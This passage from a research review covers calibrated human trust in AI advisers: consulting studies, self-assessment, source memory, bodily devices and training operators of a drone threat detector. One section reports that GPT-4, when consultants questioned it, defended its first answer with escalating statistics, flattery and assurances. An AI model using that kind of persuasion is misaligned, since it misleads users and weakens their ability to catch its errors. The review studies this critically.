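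If the 244 are indeed the same people, about 159 of them (65%) chose the right brand. The 210 or so cyborgs and self-automators would together have scored between about 60%, if all 34 or so centaurs were right, and 65%, if the centaurs did no better than average. That is about 20 points below colleagues who had no AI.

The researchers used the April 2023 version of GPT-4 and tested only one task of this difficult kind. Today's models are far more capable and might well find the details in the interview notes. If a model were nearly always right, a centaur's own analysis would be more likely to introduce errors than the model would, so self-automators could become the most accurate group, although they would still be the least able to notice when the model failed.

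### Asking the AI to check itself

The cyborgs checked the AI's work more actively than anyone else, but Candelon and colleagues found that its confident justifications sometimes convinced them of wrong answers. The problem seems to lie more in recognising errors than in checking for them. For example, a person who examines 90% of the AI's errors but recognises only 30% of those catches 27% of all its errors. Someone who examines only 30% but recognises 80% of those catches 24%, nearly as many with a third of the checking.

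A related study helps to explain why these checks were weak. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes 72 consultants who questioned GPT-4's answers on a similar problem. The model usually defended its first conclusion. It first replied with more statistics, then added apologies, flattery and assurances of openness if the consultant persisted. Further questions brought a still wider range of arguments for the same recommendation.

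Stephen Downes, who comments on educational technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case has a single correct answer. If he is right about the case, some of the model's "persuasion" was a reasonable defence of a reasonable view. His doubt would also apply to the accuracy figures for the three styles, which depend on the same kind of case.

Even so, a model that overlooked something in the interview notes may overlook it again when someone asks in the same chat whether it is sure. The centaur with the spreadsheet had a separate calculation to compare with the AI's claims. A cyborg could keep collaborating closely with the AI and still have something to compare, by reading the interview notes herself before asking for a recommendation. Evidence that does not depend on the AI protects her from its errors, and a clear boundary helps mainly by reminding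 her to use such evidence.

### Expecting to be enhanced

People who believe that a device has improved them may take chances they would otherwise avoid. *The placebo effect of human augmentation* (Villa, Kosch and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a device that did nothing. Participants wore a cap that recorded their brain activity. The researchers played no sound, but told participants that an AI was using the recordings to adjust an inaudible one that would help them follow fast-moving cards.

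In the game, a deck of cards appeared face up for one second and then shuffled too quickly for anyone to follow. Most cards won a few points, but either one or three lost hundreds. Participants turned over as many as they dared. Each participant played once believing the system was on and once believing it was off.

The description raised people's expectations. They predicted an average of 480 points with the system on and 347 with it off, and they still believed in the benefit after playing. But being told they were augmented had no clear effect on how many cards they turned over. Only those who expected a larger gain took more risks when they thought the system was on.

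This evidence is weaker than the paper's subtitle, "Anticipating cognitive augmentation increases risk-taking behavior", suggests. The analysis included only 27 people, and the researchers did not assign their expectations. A trusting or optimistic person might both expect more from the device and gamble more with it. Participants also had no AI advice to check, so the result concerns risk-taking rather than overlooked errors.

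The danger is easier to see with a device that supports the body. Villa and colleagues cite research in which people trusted exoskeletons without knowing anything about them, and favoured using them in risky situations that the designers had not planned for. They also warn that a wearer who wrongly thinks an exoskeleton is helping may injure herself by pulling too heavy a load. She would learn only from the injury that she had misjudged what she and the device could do together.

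### Judging one's own performance

Someone who thinks with an AI also has to judge how well the two of them are doing. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that this may be hard because the quality of a person's work no longer reveals their competence. People used to be able to judge their ability partly from what they produced, since a novice's essay usually read like one, but a novice using AI can produce an essay that looks like an expert's.

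Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, measured the problem with 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone in the first study had to consult ChatGPT at least once per question. The second study added a group without AI and promised extra money for accurate estimates:

| Group | Actual score | Their own estimate | Overestimate |
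|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People with AI overrated themselves by almost four points out of 20, but so did people without it. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* attributes the overestimate to using AI, but the second study suggests that the AI raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount.

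People's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones is more relevant to catching errors. In the first study, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 82 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. If we picked one right and one wrong answer at random from the same participant, the right one would have the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants were therefore poor at telling the two apart. But this study had no group of its own that worked without AI, so the figure does not show that the AI made them worse at it.

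Participants' comments are weak evidence that people who treat the AI as part of themselves overestimate their performance more. About 13% described the AI as a partner, often in phrases such as "we did this". They scored 13.1 on average but thought they had scored 18.2, an overestimate of about five points. Those who said they had trusted the AI scored the same but overestimated by just under four points. The partner group contained only 31 people, and they described the relationship after the test, when feeling successful may have made it seem closer.

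An inflated view of oneself can also lead a person to trust an AI too little. In the experiment *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people who overestimated their own performance relied on an AI's advice less than others did, and performed worse. They seem to have rejected help they needed. A person who takes credit for an AI's good work might also start overruling it. Someone who sees the AI as part of herself could trust it too much when its answers feel like her own, and too little when its advice still feels foreign.

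People also underestimate how often they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants used it on simple tasks more than people predicted they would, though there was no evidence that it saved time or effort. Over the longer term, using AI may also weaken self-monitoring. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links routine, unreflective use of AI to small or moderate declines in how accurately people judge their own thinking, but it could also be that people who monitor themselves less use AI more.

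### Remembering whose idea it was

Some checks happen later, when a lawyer rereads a brief or an engineer returns to old code. They may look more carefully at the parts the AI wrote, but only if they remember which parts those are.

To test this kind of memory, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to suggest solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Participants came up with five ideas per problem and later wrote a sentence about each, doing each step either alone or with a chatbot. Their own idea might therefore end up in a sentence written with AI, or an AI's idea in a sentence they wrote alone. A week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with new ones, and said where each idea and each sentence had come from.

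Memory was worst when people had mixed the two ways of working:

| Who did what | Odds of naming the idea's source correctly, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Idea with AI, sentence alone | 95% lower |
| Idea alone, sentence with AI | 86% lower |

These figures describe odds, not percentages of correct answers. If people who worked entirely alone remembered the source of nine ideas out of ten (odds of 9 to 1), odds 95% lower (0.45 to 1) would mean remembering about three out of ten, and odds 86% lower would mean between five and six. People who used AI for both steps remembered better than these separate effects would predict, but still worse than people who had worked alone. Participants also overestimated how accurate their memories were.

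The mixed conditions resemble the way cyborgs work, with each side building on the other's contribution. They provide the clearest evidence that close collaboration blurs the boundary. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that a writer who mistakes an AI's text for her own may trust the document too much, or may lose confidence in herself if she takes the AI's errors for her own. They did not test whether people overlooked more errors in text they had misattributed. That seems plausible, but some people are stricter with their own writing than with anyone else's.

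Software can also keep a record that people cannot keep in their heads. Zindulka and colleagues mention HaLLMark, a writing program that stores the writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. With this record, a lawyer could work as closely with the AI as she liked and still find out which citations came from it. The record would not help a drone operator who has half a second to decide whether to turn her head.

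### Who made the movement

Similar confusion occurs with bodily movement. In 1998, Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod asked people to draw a straight line to a target without seeing their hand. A computer tilted the line on the screen by up to ten degrees. People bent their movements to compensate and reached the target. When asked which way their hand had moved, they mostly described the line they had seen, not the movement they had made.

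In typing experiments published in 2010, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump distinguished two ways of noticing an error. As skilled typists copied words, the computer secretly corrected some of their mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes they had not made. The typists tended to take credit for the corrections and blame for the inserted errors. But their fingers slowed down after real mistakes, even when the screen showed the word correctly, and did not slow down after inserted ones.

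This result partly supports each side. The typists' bodies responded differently to their own errors and the computer's, as supporters of close coupling would hope. But the typists were not reliably aware of this difference, and they judged who was responsible by what appeared on the screen. A device that measured hesitation might catch errors that its wearer would never report, whereas asking the wearer who was responsible could give the wrong answer.

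A machine can even start a person's movement without the person feeling that it has taken over. In *Preemptive Action*, Shunichi Kasahara, Jun Nishida and Pedro Lopes (2019) electrically stimulated people's muscles to make them react to a target sooner than they could by themselves. With the right timing, people reacted about 80 milliseconds earlier and still largely felt that they had made the movement. That feeling faded when the stimulation came much too early.

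In that experiment, however, the machine did what the person was about to do anyway. People seem to keep their sense of agency when a machine helps them towards a goal they already have. If the stimulation had moved the hand away from the target, they would very probably have noticed. These experiments give more reason to worry about small distortions, which people adjust to without noticing, than about a robotic arm that suddenly swings the wrong way.

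### Patients who merged with an implant and patients who did not

Patients have the most experience of living with an advisory device inside the body. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried a brain implant that predicted seizures. The implant recorded brain activity and warned patients when a seizure was likely, but it did not act on the brain. Patients decided whether to take medication, stay at home or carry on.

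Patients reacted very differently to the same kind of implant. One woman came to feel that the device was part of her and that she had become more fully herself with it. It gave her the confidence to do things she had previously avoided. The warnings constantly reminded another patient of her illness, which left her distressed, estranged and feeling that she had lost control.

Six interviews cannot show how common either reaction is, or whether the patient who felt at one with her implant was more likely to obey a false warning or to relax when the device failed to warn her. Her confidence may have been justified if the device predicted her seizures accurately. The interviews do show that someone can feel united with a device that only gives advice, as the belt in the drone example would.

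People who feel estranged from a prosthesis can end up abandoning it. Elaine Biddiss and Tom Chau (2007) reviewed 25 years of research on artificial arms and hands. On average, 26% of adults had rejected body-powered devices, which the wearer moves with a cable and harness, and 23% had rejected electric ones. Among children, the figures were 45% and 35%.

Some people give up a prosthesis because it is heavy, hot or uncomfortable, or because they manage well with one hand. Abandonment is undertrust only when the device would have helped and the person stopped using it because she doubted that it would. Most of the devices in the review also contained no AI. The figures are still a useful warning to designers who assume that people will accept a machine as part of the body once it is attached.

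### From bodily devices to chatbots

No experiment described here compared how many of the same AI errors people caught through a merged interface and through a separate one. The evidence comes from separate studies of different systems. The findings on consultants, self-assessment and source memory come from chat systems. The studies of drawing, muscle stimulation, implants and prostheses involved the body. The typists used an ordinary keyboard, and Villa and colleagues' participants wore a device that did nothing.

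Some of these findings probably apply to other systems too. The typists judged who had made an error from what appeared on the screen, and the participants in the memory experiment had to work out later who had written a fluent sentence. In both cases people could not easily tell how the result had come about, so they judged by the result itself. A programmer who accepts an AI's completions as she types is in a similar position, and she probably doesn't always know which bugs are hers.

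The encouraging evidence about limbs and robotic body parts is harder to apply to chatbots. A person can feel when her limb moves wrongly because she intended a particular movement and sees the result within a fraction of a second. Someone who asks a chatbot which brand to invest in often has no view of her own, and may wait a year to learn whether the answer was right. Close coupling should therefore make a robotic thumb's errors easier to feel, but there is little reason to expect it to make errors in a chatbot's market analysis easier to notice.

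The chat studies are equally poor evidence about bodily devices. Candelon and colleagues classified the consultants by what they did, not by whether the AI felt like part of their thinking. Many of those classed as cyborgs may have experienced it as a talkative colleague. If so, we can learn little about incorporation from their errors.

The user's experience matters as well as the type of machine. catlab, a research group at Clemson University, points out that the classic findings on automation come from trained operators doing limited jobs. In *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026), it raises the open question of whether those findings hold for untrained people who use generative AI for almost anything. A drone crew can spend months with one detector and learn how it tends to fail, but a chatbot user may ask about tax law and then a rash,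 and never see enough of its mistakes on either subject to recognise the next one.

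## Which training corrects overtrust and undertrust under each framing?

Training can show an operator more of an AI's mistakes in an afternoon than she might meet in months of work. But a course that only makes her suspicious will lead her to reject more of the drone detector's right answers as well as its wrong ones. An experiment has to measure both overreliance and underreliance to show that training corrects misplaced trust. The experiments below mostly measured performance, communication or attitudes, and none reports both rates.

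### Letting operators see the tool fail

For a tool, the obvious training exercise is to let the operator see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid miss faults, while others were only told that it might fail.

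People who had experienced the misses were less complacent about the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors, which happen when an operator does nothing because the aid has raised no alarm. But they were just as complacent about the aid's diagnoses as people who had only received a warning, and they were no better at avoiding commission errors, which happen when an operator follows wrong advice. A drone operator who has trained on missed ambushes might therefore keep searching when the detector shows "no threat", yet still accept a false "threat".

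The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, even in experts. The result from Bahner and colleagues only partly fits this, because training made omission errors rarer, and the review counts those as a form of automation bias. Training can probably reduce the bias without eliminating it, though a sample of 24 people is too small to show by how much.

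Omission and commission errors are both overreliance, so counting them does not show whether trained operators also reject more good advice. There is reason to suspect they do. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures affected people more than good experiences did. An instructor who fills a short course with failures could therefore convince operators that the detector is much worse than it is.

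Telling operators how accurate a tool is might avoid this problem. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report on research for the US Air Force, describes a test in which 161 students each supervised four simulated drones whose software labelled vehicles in photographs as enemy or friendly. For each label, students could look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. Some students had four perfect drones, while others had three perfect ones and one that was right only 70% of the time. Some knew these accuracy rates in advance and received feedback after every answer.

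Students who had the faulty drone but no information about it trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. Those who had the information rated the faulty drone as less trustworthy than the others, so their trust had better resolution, but they did not perform better. One likely reason is that an accuracy figure does not show which answers are wrong.

### Reading about an AI or practising with it

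There is little evidence that general lessons on machine learning help. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a short video on how language models work did not significantly change reliance. A longer course might do better, but an operator probably needs to know about the particular system she uses.

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared ways of getting to know an AI teammate. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, 60 people each flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside one flown by an AI that followed programmed rules. Together they had to identify targets and then the weapons of any hostile ones, which meant flying within range of those weapons. The AI's aircraft could withstand more damage, so it made sense to send it towards the weapons.

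One group first read a six-page description of the AI, including its strengths and weaknesses. Another group flew a practice round with it. The third learned only how to give it commands. Each person then flew four rounds of four minutes:

| Preparation | Average score | Standard deviation of scores | Quiz on the AI's behaviour, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-page description | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
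| Practice round | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |
| Commands only | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The groups also had similar situation awareness, which the researchers tested by pausing the game and asking where the two aircraft were and how much damage they had taken.

Preparation did change how people used the AI. Both prepared groups sent it to identify weapons more often than the third group did, especially in the first two rounds, before the third group began to discover the same tactic. Bowers and colleagues also found that reading made people cautious. Many readers left all the dangerous work to the AI. This typically earned about 1,300 points but kept them from finishing early and collecting a large bonus.

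People who had practised were more willing to let the AI choose its own targets. Six people in the other two groups said they had hesitated because they did not understand that mode and did not want to experiment in a scored round. Practice may therefore reduce undertrust that comes from unfamiliarity. However, the people who had practised also reported more effort and frustration during the missions.

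Prior knowledge of AI did not clearly help. In the two prepared groups, people with experience of AI or machine learning averaged 1.45 on the quiz, and everyone else averaged 2.11. This was a weak trend in a small sample, but Bowers and colleagues suggest that the experienced participants expected the AI to work like systems they already knew. Others had misconceptions, such as believing that every machine-learning system keeps learning while people use it. The researchers recommend combining documentation, structured practice and free exploration. They did not count how often people followed the AI's mistakes, so their experiment shows how people learn to use an AI but not how to correct overtrust.

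### Practising coordination or lowering expectations

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested two training courses for working with an AI team member. It used the same kind of simulated drone mission in which crewmates had earlier learned from a computer agent to keep information to themselves. In each of 30 crews, two participants served as navigator and photographer. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher in another room following a script.

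In coordination training, the pilot demonstrated good habits during a single practice mission. It sent or requested the information needed for each photograph after 20 seconds, compared with 60 seconds in the other courses. In calibration training, crews learned that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes. It then responded late to a message, and a researcher told the crew to send the message again because the pilot might be malfunctioning. A third set of crews received ordinary training. All crews then flew five missions, and from the second mission on either the pilot or the equipment sometimes failed:

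| Outcome, compared with ordinary training | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Information volunteered for each request | More | No clear difference |
| Performance at targets | Better | No clear difference |
| Recovery from the pilot's mistakes | Better | No clear difference |
| Recovery from equipment failures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No clear difference | Higher |

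Coordination training changed how crews behaved, and calibration training changed their answers to one question. The courses did not significantly change scores on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity. Each course had only ten crews, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

It is also unclear whether calibration training made crews' trust more accurate. By the end, the pilot had repeatedly misunderstood messages and, in a simulated cyberattack, had flown towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. Crews that still trusted it might have been reasonably patient or too trusting. Only the pilot could steer the aircraft, so crews had no other option when it failed. Better calibration is more useful to an operator who can act on it, for example by searching the video herself.

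Johnson and colleagues think coordination training did not help with equipment failures because it rehearsed only a routine exchange. For example, when the photographer lost the link to the pilot, the crew had to send messages through the navigator, which none of the courses had prepared them to do.

### A team label and a planning session

Shaw also reports two experiments, each with 60 participants, in which people defended ships against missiles with a partner they believed was either human or autonomous. The experiments belong to the same line of research as Walliser's doctoral thesis *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents* (2017).

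In the first experiment, the researchers told some people to treat the partner as a teammate and others to treat it as a tool that they could direct or bypass. The team framing raised six of ten ratings, including trust, cohesion and confidence, but did not affect performance.

In the second, everyone did an activity with the partner before the mission. Some pairs played a cooperative version of Tetris, while others did a formal exercise to clarify their roles and set goals. The formal exercise raised nine of the ten ratings, and the people who completed it also scored higher in the mission.

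Shaw attributes the improvement to better social interaction. But agreeing on who defends which area is also planning, which could help even someone who thinks of the partner as a tool. The experiment compared the exercise with a game, so we can't tell how much of the benefit was social and how much was practical. Neither experiment compared a label with team-building directly. Still, together they suggest that an employer who wants better results should spend an hour on roles and goals before considering what to call the AI.

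Early guidance can also improve teamwork. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues gave people an unfamiliar logistics task and an AI to help with it. Those who received early guidance on using the AI worked with it much more robustly than those who learned at their own pace. In *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*, Wu, Lange and colleagues (2024) found the same benefit in two pilot studies of a design task, but the guidance did not improve performance on the task itself.

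In interviews from 2025, 22 competitive video gamers who already train with AI teammates favoured a different method, cross-training, in which team members learn each other's jobs. Their preference is not evidence that cross-training corrects misplaced trust, but the method would be easy to try with the drone detector. The operator would scan video unaided and learn which clips are hard. Advocates of the tool framing already recommend unaided scanning to preserve manual skill.

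### Training for a device that acts as part of the body

For body extensions, the experiments on the robotic thumb and UCLA's brain-controlled cursor measured how well people learned to control the device. The experiments did not train anyone to detect the device's errors or to work well after taking it off, so they cannot show whether training corrects overtrust in an extension.

When the belt's detector misses a threat, the belt stays still, much as the alarm stayed silent in the tool experiment by Bahner and colleagues. If the same training works for the belt, an operator who has experienced such misses should keep searching while the belt is still. The training may not help with false signals, which are more like wrong diagnoses, because experience of misses did not help with those.

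Deliberate faults could also undo incorporation, because it seems to depend on a consistent link between event and signal, and false signals break that link. One solution might be to introduce faults only after the operator has become fluent. The trainer would then have to check that the operator can still use the belt without thinking about each signal.

### How military trainers turn this into skills

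The National Academies committee began with cross-training and two other methods that have worked for human teams. Procedural training repeats a standard routine, and perturbation training disrupts the task so that the team has to find new ways to coordinate. Perturbation training would suit the equipment failures that Johnson's crews struggled with. The committee called for experiments to test whether methods for human teams also work with AI.

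The committee also recommended that teams train with both accurate and inaccurate AI, and asked researchers to study whether an AI could coach its crew in coordination, as the pilot did in Johnson's experiment. In 2022, it saw a gap in knowledge about how training affects trust in human-AI teams. It also thought team training was difficult because AI could not fully understand natural language, but language models have since removed much of that obstacle.

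In *Human-Machine Teaming*, the military researchers Dubrow and Orvis (2019) separate the skills an employer can teach operators from those it should look for when choosing people. They recommend teaching perspective taking, or trying to see the situation from the other party's point of view, because people tend to expect machines to behave like humans. They compare the problem to working with somebody from another culture.

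Some of Dubrow and Orvis's selection criteria could make overtrust worse. They favour agreeable people, partly because such people may accept an AI's suggestions without fully understanding the reasons for them, and people who generally tend to trust. These operators might make good use of a reliable detector, but they would probably also follow more of its errors. Dubrow and Orvis describe their proposals as hypotheses that still need testing.

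Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, in *There's no "I" in HAT*, add performance monitoring to the list of skills. An operator with this skill recognises poor work and knows how often to check for it, since too much checking takes time from other tasks and too little lets mistakes through. This skill is close to what the two reliance measures test. Rebensky and colleagues consider it especially important when an AI has more autonomy or riskier duties. They also recommend introducing AI as early as basic training, so that operators have time to learn its limits.

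Asiala and McCarthy (2025) point out in *Team Training in the Age of AI* that framing affects how instructors design a course. They ask whether a practice AI should help more or less at the beginning. A lot of early help might build trust, but it might also teach trainees to depend on the AI before they can judge its answers.

NATO's centre for command and control (C2COE) held a workshop on these issues at its November 2025 conference in Rotterdam. Its article *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level*, published in January 2026, summarises the recommendations. Training should use realistic scenarios instead of ideal conditions, and people should maintain the skills that machines take over. Varied scenarios and regular outside checks should keep people and machines from thinking too much alike. Participants also wanted groups to build and run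 wargames that include the new systems.

The workshop's central idea was "system literacy". *System Literacy*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, describes this as understanding how technologies, organisations and practices shape one another. A drone operator with this knowledge would recognise that a commander who rewards fast answers also encourages her to accept the detector's answers without checking them.

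Participants also advised organisations to start immediately and learn on the job. This may work for routines such as handovers, but it is a poor way to learn about rare errors, which a wargame can include on the first day. On the job, a good detector might not make an instructive mistake for weeks, and until then the operator would mainly learn from daily use that the detector is right.

### One detector, three courses

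The drone detector shows how the courses would differ in practice. Every operator works with the same model, and each course uses the detector's real errors, including people it misses at dusk and farm vehicles it mistakes for threats:

| | Tool | Team member | Extension of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Scan clips unaided, then scan others with the detector | Agree on roles and goals, then fly missions in which the AI asks questions, hands back the camera and sometimes overlooks a threat | Wear the belt until turning towards a signal is easy, then practise with missed and false signals, and with the belt off |
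| Feedback | The right answer after each clip, with a count of errors followed and right answers rejected by day and at dusk | A replay after each mission showing what information each had, when they shared it and who controlled the camera | An immediate replay showing the belt's signals, where she looked and where the threats were |
| Overreliance in the test | Wrong answers she accepts | Wrong reports she accepts, and threats she misses when the AI is silent | False signals she reports as threats, and threats she misses when the belt is still |
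| Underreliance in the test | Right answers she rejects | Right reports she overrules, and false alarms she raises when the AI is rightly silent | Correct signals she ignores, and false alarms she raises when the belt is rightly still |

The test should use new clips and run before the course, after it, and again a month later. It also needs enough AI errors. In a test of 100 clips, the detector makes only ten errors, so catching one more lowers the overreliance rate by ten percentage points. A test of 400 clips, spread over several sessions, would contain 40 errors and 360 right answers.

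Suppose the tool course lowers an operator's overreliance from 80% to 50%. She now follows 20 of the 40 errors instead of 32, which gives her 12 more correct decisions. But each percentage point of additional underreliance costs her 3.6 correct decisions, because there are 360 right answers to reject. The course improves her accuracy only if her underreliance rises by less than

12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 percentage points.

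An instructor who counted only the errors the trainee caught would call the course a success even if the trainee's underreliance had risen by ten points and she was making more mistakes overall. But if a commander considers following a wrong answer five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, catching the 12 errors offsets rejecting 60 right answers, and the course is worthwhile as long as underreliance rises by less than about 17 points.

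The instructor can pack many errors into a short drill, but should tell operators that the detector fails less often in the field. The test should use the real error rate. A comparison group should spend the same number of hours on ordinary practice, since operators may improve simply by seeing more clips.

The test should also have consequences, because a drone operator who trusts the detector appropriately in a classroom may overrule it too often when lives are at stake. Shaw describes an experiment in which 30 people shared the defence of a no-fly zone with an autonomous partner. Each received $50, but some could lose $40 of it for a poor score and others only $10. Those with more to lose intervened more often in the partner's area, but did not score significantly higher.

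### When the model changes

Updating an AI can make its operators' training out of date. Dubrow and Orvis warn that an AI may change without notice and that operators may not know what changed or why. The National Academies committee expects that instructors will have to reassess training constantly. None of the experiments above tested retraining after an update, but simple arithmetic shows that even a better model can make retraining necessary.

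Suppose that 20 of every 100 clips show a street at dusk, where the old detector makes most of its errors. The operator has learned to accept all its daylight answers and to question those at dusk. At dusk, she rejects three-quarters of its wrong answers and a quarter of its right ones. An update then fixes the problem at dusk but introduces new errors in daylight, and nobody tells her:

| Per 100 clips | Old model | Updated model |
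|---|---|---|
| Right answers by the model alone | 90 | 94 |
| Model's errors in daylight | 2 | 6 |
| Model's errors at dusk | 8 | 0 |
| Errors the operator follows | 4 | 6 |
| Right answers the operator rejects | 3 | 5 |
| Correct decisions by the operator | 93 | 89 |

The detector has improved by four points, but the operator's performance has fallen by four because she did exactly what she had learned. She used to do better than the detector alone and now does worse. Her overreliance has risen from 40% to 100%, and her underreliance from 3.3% to 5.3%.

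She does not need to repeat the whole course after every update. The developer or instructor could run both versions of the model on the same set of clips and show her the clips where their answers differ. She could then retake a short version of the test, and return to the exercises only if either rate has worsened. For an AI team member, someone should also check that it still speaks up and hands over tasks as before. Even a small change in what one of the belt's signals means may require new physical practice.

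### Skills, failures and remedies compared

| Framing | Skills to train | Typical trust failure | Tested remedy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Knowing the system's limits, recognising its failures, working without it | Complacency and automation bias, or disuse after false alarms | Experiencing misses reduced omission errors but not commission errors (Bahner and colleagues). Accuracy information and feedback improved trust ratings but not performance (Shaw) | Limited: the effect on omission errors comes from 24 people, and the cost in underreliance is unknown |
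| Team member | Sharing information, handing over tasks, monitoring each other, knowing when to overrule the AI | Expecting human judgement or loyalty, then rejecting the AI after a disappointment | Coordination training improved communication and recovery from the AI's mistakes (Johnson and colleagues). Setting roles and goals improved scores (Shaw). Warnings and team labels mainly changed attitudes | Moderate for teamwork and performance in simulations, weak for correcting reliance |
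| Extension of the body | Using the device fluently, noticing its errors, working after taking it off | Mistaking its errors for one's own perceptions, or rejecting it as foreign | Practice improves control, but the experiments above tested no remedy for misplaced trust | Good for learning simple devices, absent for correcting trust |
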